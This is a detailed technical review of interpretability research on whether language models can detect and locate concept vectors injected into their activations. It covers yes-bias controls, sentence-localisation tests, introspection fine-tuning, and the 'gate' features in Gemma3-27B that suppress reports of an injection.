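The blog post reports similar evidence from a search for the range of layers in which injecting "cat" most raised the probability of "yes". vgel settled on layers 18 to 33. With the document, injections there raised the probability to 89% for "cat" and 73% for "bread". But steering in those layers no longer made the model talk about cats or bread in ordinary conversation.

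Across the 24 prompts, a higher probability of "yes" after an injection was associated with higher mutual information, with a correlation of 0.68. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that the two tasks draw on a common ability. But that probability ignores false alarms, so a prompt that makes the model say "yes" to everything scores well. Mutual information was highest where detection was no better than chance. In the two larger models, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.19, and neither was statistically significant.

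Successful identification shows that information about the concept survives in the cache and influences later computation. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, object that a concept can persist without the model recognising it as injected. If "love" is still active in the stored values, it may just make the matching item on the list stand out. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, describing the ability as "concept-specific intervention reporting" and not claiming to have found second-order access.

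### The loss in the last layers

The researchers applied the logit lens to each layer to see where the signal arises, and added up the probabilities of several forms of "yes", including the Chinese equivalent. Although the injection ends at layer 42, its effect on "yes" appears only at about layer 48. The gap between injected and ordinary runs is largest around layers 58 to 62, where "yes" approaches 100% after an injection. It then falls sharply in the last two or three layers. Mutual information follows a similar pattern and peaks at layers 61 and 62.

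The model may detect the injection and then suppress the report in its last layers. Alternatively, the logit lens may exaggerate the earlier signal. *U-Space* (2026) explains that the lens treats the remaining layers as if they did nothing. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens has a systematic error of about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. It also found that the statistical structure of the activations often changes sharply at the final layer, which is where the signal in Qwen drops.

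A uniform error could produce the published pattern even if no information about the injection were lost. Suppose that the lens gives "yes" a log-odds of +5.0 at layer 60 after an injection and +0.6 without one. If the last layers subtract 5.4 in both cases, the probabilities change as follows:

| | Layer 60 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| With injection | 99% | 40% |
| Without injection | 65% | 0.8% |

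The injection adds 4.4 to the log-odds at both points, so its effect reaches the output intact. Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that the model had suppressed an almost certain "yes". The layer-60 values are invented, but the blog post gives some support to this explanation. vgel found two rises in the probability of "yes". The earlier one, between layers 46 and 52, appeared only after strong injections with a long prompt. The later one, which peaked around layers 60 to 62, also appeared more weakly in runs without injection. The probability of "yes" fell in the last two layers in every case, so at least part of the fall occurs with or without an injection.

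The researchers removed the "no injection" option before calculating mutual information, so a general preference for "no" doesn't explain the drop. But the last layers might make the model favour particular digits regardless of the concept, which would also lower the mutual information.

Two papers give some reason to take the lens seriously here. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) notes that the lens works better near the output, and the peak is only a few layers from the end. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the lens with a trained version that corrects each layer, and the two agreed at least 99.2% of the time on whether a model already favoured the right answer to a reasoning problem. That study didn't test questions about injections, so it doesn't settle how accurate the lens is in this case.

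Lederman and Mahowald found a similar late fall in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. On trials where the model denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. Injections lowered the ratio on unrelated questions whose answer is no, which is good evidence against a general yes-bias in the lens readings. But Lederman and Mahowald selected trials that ended in a denial, so the ratio had to be low at the output and had to fall whenever the middle layers favoured "yes".

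The logit lens is correlational, as Barez and colleagues stress, so only an intervention on the late layers could show whether they suppress the report. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used activation patching, one such intervention, to study a simpler failure, miscounting the letters in a word. In Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, they found that a few late components, mainly the MLP blocks in the last two layers, made the correct count less likely. Even in this simpler case, the failure may partly reflect a fixed tendency, because the Qwen and Gemma models usually answered "1" whatever the word.

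Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not run such a test. They suggest that training on human feedback may have taught the model to deny unusual abilities, that claims to have such abilities may be rare in its original training text, or that it may default to "no" on unfamiliar questions. Macar and colleagues (2026) have since found components in another model, Gemma3-27B, that control whether it makes such reports, but nobody has looked for them in the 32-billion-parameter model.

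### Prompts that help one model and mislead another

The 24 prompt conditions combine four descriptions of the intervention with six choices of added text. The researchers scored each one by balanced accuracy:

accuracy = ½ × [ P(yes | injection) + P(no | no injection) ]

A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. This model scored 50.1% on the main prompt, which correctly describes the injection, and about 70% when the document on introspection was added. With the same document, it scored about 84% when the prompt falsely said that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights, so it evidently doesn't need a correct account of what happened to it.

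The best result, 84.0%, came from combining the Latin filler with a vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient. The model scored 68% on this question even without added text. The question is easier because a model can answer "yes" when a concept is strongly active, without detecting that anyone put it there. The highest score is therefore weaker evidence of self-knowledge than a lower score on a question that mentions injection.

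Added text can also reverse the effect. When a poetic text about attention was added to the main prompt, the injection lowered the probability of "yes" from 47% to 30%. The larger models also scored differently on the main prompt.

| Model | No added text | With the document on introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

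Without added text, an injection raised Llama-3.3-70B's probability of answering "yes" by 50.5 points. With the document added, the model answered "yes" 97% of the time when there was no injection. Its score of 37.9% implies that it answered "yes" only about 73% of the time when there was one, so an injection now made "yes" less likely.

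## Yes-bias in small models and the localisation tests that avoid it

In both Lindsey's and Pearson-Vogel's experiments, the models were almost certain of the answers to the control questions, so an injection could do little to shift those answers. Several researchers have since measured how far an injection shifts the log-odds of "yes" on each question. In small models, much of the apparent detection turned out to be a shift towards "yes" that also affects unrelated questions. This led to tests that ask the model where the injection is, because a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't help it answer that question.

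### Steered models that accept 1 + 1 = 3

In *Introspection or confusion?* (2025), Victor Godet, a physicist at the French research centre CNRS, tried to reproduce Lindsey's result in small open models. They ranged from Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters to a Mistral model with 22 billion. He asked each model whether it detected an injected thought, told it to answer only "yes" or "no", and added a steering vector at the last token. The vector was the difference between a greeting in capitals and the same greeting in ordinary letters. The models always answered "no" without the vector but sometimes answered "yes" with it, and random vectors had a similar effect.

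Godet then asked the steered models whether they believed that 1 + 1 = 3, and they sometimes said "yes" to that too. The log-odds of "yes" followed the same pattern on both questions as he increased the injection strength, and they rose and fell together as he moved the injection from layer to layer. At a medium strength, the Mistral model said "yes" to the question about injected thoughts and "no" to the sum. The answers differed simply because the log-odds for the question about injected thoughts had crossed zero first, but an experimenter who recorded only the answers would have counted this as a detection with a clean control.

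He explains the pattern as noise. The difference between the "yes" and "no" logits is around zero on average, so a strong disturbance tends to pull a very negative difference back towards zero. On this account, the model becomes less confident in "no" rather than coming to favour "yes".

The pattern held for only some concepts when a reader repeated the test on Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. Answers to the injection question and the control shifted by almost the same amount for concepts such as "water", but answers to the injection question shifted clearly more for others, such as "sandwich".

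### Two versions of a Llama study

The two versions of a study of Llama-3.1-8B reached opposite conclusions. The first, *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025), found that the model detected and named the injected concept 20% of the time with Lindsey's prompt, about the same rate as Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers took this as a sign that introspection does not require a very large model.

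The 20% came from the best combination of layer, strength and vector type, and the average over all combinations was 3.3%. The 20% may also represent only two successes. The researchers sampled at temperature 0, and the revised version lists only ten concepts. If the first version used the same ten, the model named two of them.

In the first version, the model classified injections as weak, moderate, strong or very strong with 18.3% accuracy over all settings, below the 25% expected from guessing. The most positive result, up to 70% accuracy, came from injections at a single strength, 9, for which "moderate" is always the right answer. A model that usually output "moderate" would score well there.

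For the revised version, Hahami and colleagues measured the yes-bias directly by injecting a vector and calculating how far it shifted the log-odds of "yes" on two kinds of question. One was whether the model had detected an injected thought, and the others, like Lindsey's controls, had an obvious answer of "no". Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the correlation between the two shifts was 0.999. The shifts were also the same size, which a high correlation alone would not establish, with an average difference of −0.006. The general shift towards "yes" therefore explained all of the apparent detection.

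The same researchers repeat these figures in a later paper on training models to introspect, but in its appendix they draw the opposite conclusion. They describe −0.006 as the average shift on the control question alone, which would mean that the control did not shift and the detection was genuine. The appendix also lists a different set of layers and strengths, which would be unlikely to produce identical results. The paper's main text agrees with the revised study and with Godet's curves, so the appendix is probably wrong.

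A yes-bias also makes the 20% naming rate easier to explain. Once the model has output "yes", it has to name something, and a vector that is still active makes its own concept a likely word. This first-order leakage can produce the correct name without any detection.

### Why the starting point matters

*Introspection or entropy?*, a blog post, extends the comparison to 14 open models from five families, with 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths. Each model's introspection score is its shift on the detection question minus its shift on factual questions. The average score was +0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.138 to +0.163, but individual models scored far from zero in both directions. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters scored +4.14 and a Llama model with 3 billion scored +3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and a Qwen model with 32 billion scored −2.83. The near-zero average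 therefore does not show that every model lacks the ability to introspect.

The author compares logit differences because answer rates depend heavily on a question's starting log-odds. The probabilities below illustrate this for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They are calculated from its average log-odds, assuming "yes" and "no" are the only options.

| Question | Log-odds without injection | Average shift | P(yes) before → after |
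|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | −2.4 | +0.72 | 8% → 16% |
| Factual | −8.9 | +3.55 | 0.01% → 0.5% |

In probabilities, the injection seems to affect mainly the detection question. In log-odds, it moved the factual questions about five times as far.

The difference in starting points also complicates the score itself. The post traces the shifts to the model's confidence before the injection: the more certain the model was of "no", the further its log-odds moved towards zero. Suppose that an injection removes a fixed fraction c of the model's confidence:

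shift = −c × (log-odds without injection)

In the table, c is 0.30 for the detection question and 0.40 for the factual ones, so both kinds of question lost similar fractions of their log-odds. Most of the score of −2.83 therefore comes from their different log-odds before the injection, and the score is weak evidence for or against introspection. A fair control question must have about the same log-odds as the detection question before the injection.

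If injections reduce confidence, they should push the answer to "Is the Earth round?" away from "yes", which a simple yes-bias does not predict. This happened in several models, including Qwen3-235B and Gemma 27B, but not all. Grouping the results by question instead of by model made the pattern clearer. Answers that started as a strong "yes" or a strong "no" both moved towards zero.

In another test, the author asked about one concept while injecting a very different one, such as asking about "oceans" while injecting "masquerades". No model was significantly more likely to say "yes" when the two concepts matched, so any effect the injections had on the answers did not depend on the concept in the question.

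A researcher on *Latent Introspection* objected that the post's experiments, unlike the paper's, kept the steering on while the models answered, which adds noise and lets the vector affect the answer directly. The objection is sound, so the post's results apply only to experiments with active steering. But controls with a matched starting point are still needed, and the cache experiments also lacked them.

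A control may need to resemble the detection question in content as well. Lederman and Mahowald found little general yes-bias in Qwen3-235B on simple factual questions. But at many layers, the model was as likely to report that a thought had been injected into another model as into itself. Even at a layer and strength where it did better, in 29% of trials it claimed to feel that it had hands. It also answered "yes" in 16.3% of coherent trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" to the detection question more often than to any of these, so some of the effect remained after the controls.

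### Asking where instead of whether

In comments on the early work, Godet proposed steering only the first or second half of a prompt and asking the model which half contained the injected thought, so that both conditions would contain the same amount of noise. He developed the idea in *Introspection via localization* (2025). His prompt lists five short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and he adds a concept vector to every token of one of them. He also writes the model's reply up to the sentence number, including a statement that the model detects an injected thought.

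A yes-bias cannot produce the right number. Suppose that the injection is in sentence k, and write the logit for each number j as

logit(j) = p(j) + b + s × [j = k]

Here p(j) is the model's ordinary preference for that number, b is a shift that affects all the numbers equally, and s is the effect of the injection on the correct number. The bracket equals 1 if j is k and 0 otherwise. Because b is the same for every number, it never changes which one scores highest. The preferences p(j) could still affect the answer, so Godet injects the same concept into each of the five sentences in turn. A model that always answers "3" is then right exactly once in five attempts.

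He found above-chance accuracy in models with about 1 billion parameters or more. In Gemma-3 27B, accuracy reached 98% at the best layer, although he made only 50 predictions per layer.

In the revised version of their study, Hahami and colleagues ran the same test with ten sentences. Llama-3.1-8B picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They also replaced their flawed strength test. In the new one, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, asked which injection was stronger, then swapped the strengths and asked again. A model that always picks the first sentence would score 50%. The Llama model scored up to 83%.

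In these tests, the model is told there is an injection to find. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, removed this assumption by adding "none" to the possible answers. They injected a concept at one of ten tokens, or nowhere, and read the answer from the first output position. The table gives averages over six ways of labelling the tokens.

| Model | Names the right token after an injection | Answers "none" without one |
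|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These models can therefore report a change without being told that there is one. The results are weaker for Llama, which wrongly named a token in 87% of uninjected trials when its digit labels were out of order. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in a first round, so accuracy would be lower for a random concept. They then traced the reports to small groups of attention heads.

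An injection may not need meaningful content for a model to locate it. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters on two changes that have no meaning. Dropout sets a random share of the activations to zero and scales up the rest, and Gaussian noise adds random numbers. Each test applied one of these changes to one of two sentences. All the models could pick the altered sentence with about 80% accuracy or more, and most reached 100%.

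By contrast, when Zou and colleagues replaced their concept vectors with random directions of the same size, accuracy fell below 10%. They changed a single token at one layer, while Fornasiere and colleagues changed a whole sentence at every layer. A model can also score below chance if it often answers "none", which counts as an error. So the two results are compatible if models can report a large random change but not a small one.

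### Good localisation without a "yes"

A model can do well at localisation and still deny that anything happened. Godet suggests that small models do this because they have trouble putting the detection into words, and writes that the model seems "unwilling to admit it can introspect".

There is a simpler way to describe the gap, because choosing between two sentences doesn't require a threshold, while answering "yes" does. Suppose that a model computes a noisy measure of how unusual each sentence is, with an average of 0 for ordinary sentences, 2 for altered ones, and a standard deviation of 1. If it picks the higher of two values, it is right with probability

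Φ(2 / √2) ≈ 92%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now suppose that it says "yes" to a single sentence only when the value exceeds 4. It detects an altered sentence with probability Φ(2 − 4) ≈ 2%, and raises a false alarm about three times in 100,000. The same signal gives almost perfect localisation and almost no detection. Nothing inside the model blocks the signal, and the only obstacle is a strict threshold.

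Olmo3.1-32B, one of the models tested by Fornasiere and colleagues, behaves much like this. It locates the altered sentence with more than 95% accuracy but rarely says "yes" when asked whether a single sentence was altered. The researchers traced this to a stage of training that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which made the model more reluctant to say "yes" when uncertain but no less sensitive to the change. Most of the other models said "yes" more often as the change became stronger, and the researchers report that their controls rule out a general yes-bias. The bias in Llama-3.1-8B under steering therefore does not appear in every small model or with every kind of change.

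### Why only early injections work

In the sentence test with Llama-3.1-8B, Hahami and colleagues found that injections worked in roughly the first six of the model's 32 layers. In layers 11 to 20, accuracy fell to chance or below.

Part of the reason is the structure of a transformer. The experimenter changes the activations at one sentence, but the model chooses its answer at the last token. Only attention can carry information between positions, so the change has to come early enough for later attention layers to carry it forward. A change made after the last layer could not affect the answer. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues confirmed this route in OLMo 3. When they blocked all attention from the altered sentence to later tokens, no trace of the change reached those tokens.

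Hahami and colleagues followed the signal after an injection at layer 2, using five sentences. At layer 3, all 32 attention heads increased their attention most towards the altered sentence in every trial. The signal then weakened, and heads in the last third of the model identified the altered sentence only 37% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The model needed more layers to turn the signal into an answer. According to the logit lens, the correct number was ahead in 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20.

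Over the same layers, the altered activations gradually returned towards their normal values, so a late injection leaves the model too few layers to detect the change and convert it into a number. The researchers conclude that localisation relies on general-purpose attention rather than a special circuit for introspection. The uniform response at layer 3 supports this, since all 32 heads are unlikely to specialise in detecting injections.

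The size of the injection could be another cause. The researchers added vectors of the same length at every layer, but activations usually grow as they pass through a model, so the same vector would be a smaller change in later layers. Rubin and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling each vector to the typical size of the activations at its layer. Even so, the fully pretrained OLMo 3 model with 32 billion parameters located 89.6% of injections at the first layer and only 37.7% at the seventh, so relative size cannot explain the whole decline.

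How early the injection must be varies between models, and Gemma-3 27B did best at layer 18 of 62. Lindsey's detection experiment worked best even later, but the vector stayed active during the reply, so its effect did not have to carry forward to the point where the model produced its answer. This may also be why the first version of the Llama study found better strength classification at later layers.

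### Training a model with 1 billion parameters

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) ran both tests on three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and three Gemma-4 models with about 2, 4 and 26 billion. It used 1,000 concept vectors, half for concrete nouns and half for abstract ideas such as determinism.

At the best layer and strength, every model except the smallest was clearly above chance. With five sentences to choose from, the 3-billion-parameter Llama located about 65% of injections and the 8-billion-parameter Llama about 88%. The 1-billion-parameter Llama never exceeded the 20% expected from guessing. On the strength comparison with abstract concepts, the Gemma models scored about 85%, 90% and 95%, in order of size.

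The researchers then trained the Llama models to localise. Each training example has ten sentences, one of them injected, and the model is rewarded for giving that sentence's number. The table shows the main results for the 1-billion-parameter model, averaged over all the layers and strengths tested. For the last three rows, the researchers chose a layer at random for each training example.

| Training | Localisation (chance 10%) | Strength comparison (chance 50%) |
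|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 30.2% |
| Random noise vectors | 14.9% | 37.6% |
| Concept vectors | 60.6% | 47.8% |
| Concept vectors, also naming the concept | 55.5% | 52.2% |

Localisation improved greatly on test concepts that were not in the training set. When training injections were always at the same layer, the model reached only 28.2%, so varying the layer was important. The larger Llama models improved less, from 14.4% to 34.7% and from 16.8% to 28.3%.

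Training raised the score from 30.2% to 52.2%, which is only about chance, though Hahami and colleagues also describe the rise as a skill that transferred to a task the model never practised. Because the test swaps the two strengths, a model that ignores the injections scores 50% even if it always picks the first sentence. To score 30.2%, the untrained model must have chosen the weaker injection most of the time. So it was already sensitive to strength but answered in the wrong direction, and training removed this tendency on average.

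The best single setting gives better evidence of transfer, as the score there rose from 49.9% to 100%. The average stayed near 50% because other settings scored poorly. So the model seems to have learned something that helps with comparing strengths, but only for some layers and strengths.

The tables contain errors, so their results warrant caution. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on noise, the main text gives the same scores as before training, 16.8% and 44.1%, while the appendix gives 10.0% for both. A score of 10% in a two-way choice would be very unusual and probably reflects a fault in the evaluation.

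The researchers conclude that even a model with 1 billion parameters contains what it needs for introspection and lacks only the training to express it. Work by Rubin and colleagues suggests how little a model might need to contain. They trained a linear probe on the last-token activations of OLMo 3 32B to identify which of nine sentences had been altered. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, a tiny part of the total, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model itself answered at chance. By the end of pretraining, the model's accuracy had reached 89.6%.

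The probe also scored 37.2% when the model's weights were still random, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. In another test, a signal remained in random networks 256 tokens after the sentences, even though the prompt asked no question. An injection can therefore leave a trace of its location even in an untrained network. Training a small model to localise may only teach it to connect this easily available trace to the right number, which is useful but much less than a general ability to inspect its own computation. The probe result doesn't prove this, because the model may rely on different features from the ones the probe found.

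### The sentence that seems most abstract

An injection might make a model choose the altered sentence whatever the question. Godet checked this by asking which sentence the model preferred, and it chose the altered one at chance rates. In a stronger check, Fornasiere and colleagues altered one of two sentences and asked an easy question about their meaning, such as which one was about animals. A model that always chose the altered sentence would be right half the time. The models were right more than 95% of the time, at injection strengths where they could also locate the change.

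A reader of Godet's post then tried other questions on Qwen2.5-14B. When asked which sentence had the injected thought, the model chose correctly 89.2% of the time. It also chose the injected sentence 90.0% of the time when asked which was the most abstract, and 80.4% when asked which stood out. When asked which was the most concrete, it chose the injected sentence only 1.0% of the time, far below the 20% expected by chance. The reader pointed out that Godet had made his vectors from pairs such as "dog" and "animal" or "fire" and "light", so they may represent abstractness in general.

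Godet replied that this confirmed his view. He found it natural for the model to perceive an injected thought as more abstract or as standing out, and suggested using many such questions to map how it perceives the injection.

He is right that the answers depend on the activations. The sentences are the same in every condition, so only the injection can indicate which one to choose. But the results also fit an explanation that doesn't require the model to have any knowledge of its own state. The vector could make "The dog barks loudly" seem abstract, just as different wording would. When asked about an injected thought, the model could then pick the sentence that seems least like the others. Similarly, a person can point to the one blurred line on a page without knowing whether the fault is in the print or in their eyes.

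Another reader tested this by making one sentence odd without any injection. Qwen2.5-14B named a sentence with typing errors as the site of the injected thought every time, and a sentence in French 87% of the time. When one sentence had an injection and another had typing errors, the model chose the one with errors 94% of the time and the injected one 6%. Warning it that one sentence might be a decoy hardly changed this. But it chose an injected sentence over a French one by 60% to 37%, so it seems to choose whichever sentence is more conspicuous.

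### Sensitivity or self-knowledge

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, meaning the report must depend on internal states that nobody could work out from the input. The second is second-order computation, meaning the model must represent something about its own states. Localisation meets the first condition by design, because the text does not reveal which sentence the experimenter changed.

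High accuracy at detecting injections cannot establish that a model represents itself. Singh and colleagues describe a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector passes a limit. It would detect large injections reliably, yet it has no representation of itself. They compare the missing self-representation to a feature of some programming languages that lets a program obtain a description of its own variables. An ordinary program only uses its variables, just as every transformer uses its activations.

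They also tested four open models with prompts that pushed the model towards a concept through text instead of injection. A model that recognises changes to its activations as such should be able to tell these trials from real injections. The models often classified them as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. Although this experiment tested detection, its result agrees with those for typing errors and French sentences.

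Localisation tests therefore show that sensitivity to the change can reach the output in models with only a few billion parameters, which is more than the yes/no tests established for Llama-3.1-8B. They do not show that a model knows its own state, however high its score, because it can succeed just by locating an unusual sentence. Singh and colleagues argue that researchers need tests on which a model that knows its own state would answer differently from one that only locates unusual sentences and, ultimately, evidence from inside the model of a separate process that represents the change.

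## The circuit between detecting a change and reporting it

In the localisation tests, models often picked out the altered sentence, yet some still answered "no" when asked whether anything had changed. A strict threshold for "yes" could explain this, but some part of the network has to implement that threshold. Two studies from 2026 looked for that part in models that report some injections and miss others, which made it possible to compare trials in which the model reported the change with trials in which it didn't.

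### Reported and denied injections in Gemma3-27B

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues repeated Lindsey's concept-injection experiment on Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. They injected each of 500 concepts at layer 37 in 100 trials and had another language model grade the replies. Gemma reported an injection in 38.2% of these trials on average, and in none of the trials without one.

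Detection rates varied widely between concepts. The model detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. It reported "garlic" in every trial but never reported "silk" or "mirrors". In some trials, the injected concept influenced the text even though the model denied detecting it. After an injection of "irony", for example, the model denied detecting anything and then compared itself to a character in a philosophical joke.

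Whether Gemma makes false reports depends on the prompt. It made some when the prompt did not mention injections, and when the prompt described an injection as something on the tip of the tongue. Numbering a trial 30 reliably led the model to report a thought about apples, so the researchers used only the numbers 1 to 10.

They measured identification separately by starting the reply with a statement that the model detects a thought, then letting the model name the thought. Detection worked best with injections in the middle layers, while identification improved towards the later layers. This suggests that the two abilities depend on largely different components.

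### Features that promote "no" by default

To find the components behind detection, Macar and colleagues replaced the output of each component, one at a time, during an injection with its average output from ordinary runs. Replacing the output of the MLP block at layer 45 had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This block was also the only component that clearly raised detection when they copied its output from an injected run into an ordinary one. No single attention head or attention layer was critical.

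They then used transcoders to divide the MLP activity into features, and scored each feature by its direct effect on the choice between "yes" and "no":

score = activation × w · (u_yes − u_no)

Here w is the vector that the feature adds to the residual stream, and u_yes and u_no are the output layer's vectors for the two words. The researchers selected the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "no" as candidate gate features. In ordinary text, many of these respond just before a negative answer or in phrases such as "say no". The strongest one is most active when there is no injection, and its activity falls as the researchers add or subtract more of the concept vector, so a graph of its activity against injection strength looks like an upside-down V.

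Two experiments tested whether the gates affect the answer. In the first, the researchers injected a concept but returned the gates to their ordinary, higher values. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, so most reports depend on the gates becoming less active. In the second, they injected nothing but gave the gates the lower values they have during an injection. The model reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials. Lowering the gates is therefore enough to produce some reports, but fewer than a real injection does.

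Returning the gates to their ordinary values had less effect on identification, which fell from 57.7% to 46.2%. The concept evidently has other routes to the output, which may explain how "irony" could affect a reply that denied the injection. The same experiments on the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "yes" changed almost nothing.

### How an injection suppresses the gates

A single feature can't produce the upside-down V by reading the injection directly. Let s be the injection strength, negative when the researchers subtract the vector. A feature that reads s through one weight w has the activity

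g = max(0, b + w·s)

This can rise or fall as s increases, but it can't peak in the middle. Two earlier features solve the problem if one responds to positive values of s, the other responds to negative values, and both suppress the gate:

g = max(0, b − c·max(0, s) − c·max(0, −s)) = max(0, b − c·|s|)

Macar and colleagues looked for such earlier features and called them evidence carriers. Each becomes more active as an injection in its preferred direction gets stronger, and its output suppresses the gates. The carriers are most common at layer 38, just after the injection, while the gates lie in layers 45 to 61. Some carriers respond to a particular subject; when the concept is "granite", for example, one of them is a feature for geological terms. Others respond to interjections and changes of topic in informal text, whatever the concept.

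When the researchers removed the injection's effect on all the carriers of the strongest gate, the gate's activity roughly doubled for six example concepts, including "monuments", which the model never reported. The carriers therefore respond to "monuments" and suppress the gate, but not enough to change the model's answer.

The effect of partly suppressing the gates is easy to see in log-odds. Suppose the gates contribute 8 in favour of "no" when nothing is injected, and everything else contributes 2 in favour of "yes".

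| Gates' push towards "no" | Log-odds of "yes" | P(yes) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (no injection) | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 (partly suppressed) | −2 | 12% |
| 1 (almost off) | +1 | 73% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an injection can halve the gates' activity and still produce a "no" in most trials.

The evidence for individual carriers is much weaker than the evidence for the gates. Resetting 441,000 carriers to their ordinary values lowered detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, about as much as resetting 200 gates. Resetting so many features removes much of the injection's effect on the model, so the result is weak evidence about any one of them. Giving all the carriers their injected values in an ordinary run raised detection only to about 10.5%. The strongest gate's activity is also only weakly related to which concepts succeed, with a correlation of −0.228 with the detection rate, which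 corresponds to about 5% of the variation.

### Evidence against a single "yes" direction

Suppressing a feature that promotes "no" raises the log-odds of "yes", as directly promoting "yes" would. The gates also respond to negative answers in ordinary text, so an injection might suppress them whatever the question is. A direct test would inject the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and check whether the gates stay active. Macar and colleagues instead tested whether some concept vectors point in a direction that makes the model say "yes".

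They divided the concepts into 242 that the model detected at least 32% of the time and 258 that it detected less often. They then calculated d, the direction from the average vector of the second group to the average of the first, and split each concept vector v into a part along d and a remainder r:

v = (v · d) d + r

If only the part along d mattered, exchanging that part between the groups would reverse their detection rates, and exchanging the remainders would do nothing. In fact, both exchanges had similar effects:

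| Concepts | Unchanged | Part along d exchanged | Remainder exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Seldom detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

The direction d still has a substantial effect. It separates concrete, factual content from vague or uncertain content, and steering the model along it in ordinary conversations made its replies more assertive. Some concepts may therefore produce more reports partly because their vectors make the model more assertive.

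A second test used the difference between two concept vectors, A − B, and its opposite, B − A. For any direction d:

d · (A − B) = −d · (B − A)

The two vectors both triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of often-detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of seldom-detected ones. This could not happen if detection required a large positive value along one direction, because then at most one of the two vectors could trigger it.

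These results rule out a single "yes" direction as the full explanation. They are weaker evidence against Godet's suggestion that any strong disturbance makes a model less certain of "no", because a disturbance and its opposite could both do that. Other results make his explanation less likely for Gemma. If the disturbance's size mattered, longer concept vectors should be easier to detect, but the correlation between length and detection was slightly negative (−0.151).

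### What preference training changes

Gemma's base model claimed an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and in about 40% of trials with one. A stricter threshold for claiming an injection would lower both rates equally and leave no difference between them, so it could not produce the assistant's behaviour. Training the model as an assistant must therefore have made its answer depend on whether there was an injection.

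Macar and colleagues looked for the responsible stage in OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of training. The base model claimed many injections that had not happened, and so did the version after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. Accurate detection first appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the training minimises

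loss = −log σ(β·m), with m = log[ π(w) / π_ref(w) ] − log[ π(l) / π_ref(l) ]

Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model made before this stage, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

The researchers trained the supervised version themselves on 5,000 pairs to isolate the cause. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, in percentage points.

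| Version of OLMo-3.1-32B | Detection minus false positives |
|---|---|
| Developers' supervised version | −11.5 |
| Further supervised training on preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with preferences assigned at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Developers' DPO version | +9.8 |

A negative score means the model reported an injection less often when there was one than when there was none. This can happen because the grader counts an incoherent reply as a failure to detect, and strong injections make replies less coherent.

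The effect seems to depend on the contrast between better and worse answers. A different training objective with the same contrast scored +14.3, and DPO without the frozen copy scored +12.8. The subject of the answers mattered less, since pairs about mathematics alone gave +7.8 and multilingual pairs alone gave +14.9. Macar and colleagues did not find out why training on such subjects would help a model detect injections. DPO also can't fully explain Gemma's score, because applying it to Gemma's base model gave +4.6 at best, compared with +38.2 for Google's own assistant version.

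They conclude that the circuit is absent from base models, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence about behaviour. The strongest gate's upside-down V is much fainter in Gemma's base model but still present. They also read the base model's features with transcoders trained on the assistant version, which may fit the base model less well. Replacing whole MLP blocks doesn't require transcoders, and no block stood out in the base model. But that test measures whether detection drops, and the base model didn't detect changes reliably in the first place.

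Models have some sensitivity to internal changes before preference training. The OLMo base model that Rubin and colleagues tested could locate most injections at the first layer, although they note that their experiments do not test the yes/no result. Fornasiere and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo-3.1-32B located dropout and noise better than chance, and that every later version did so with more than 95% accuracy.

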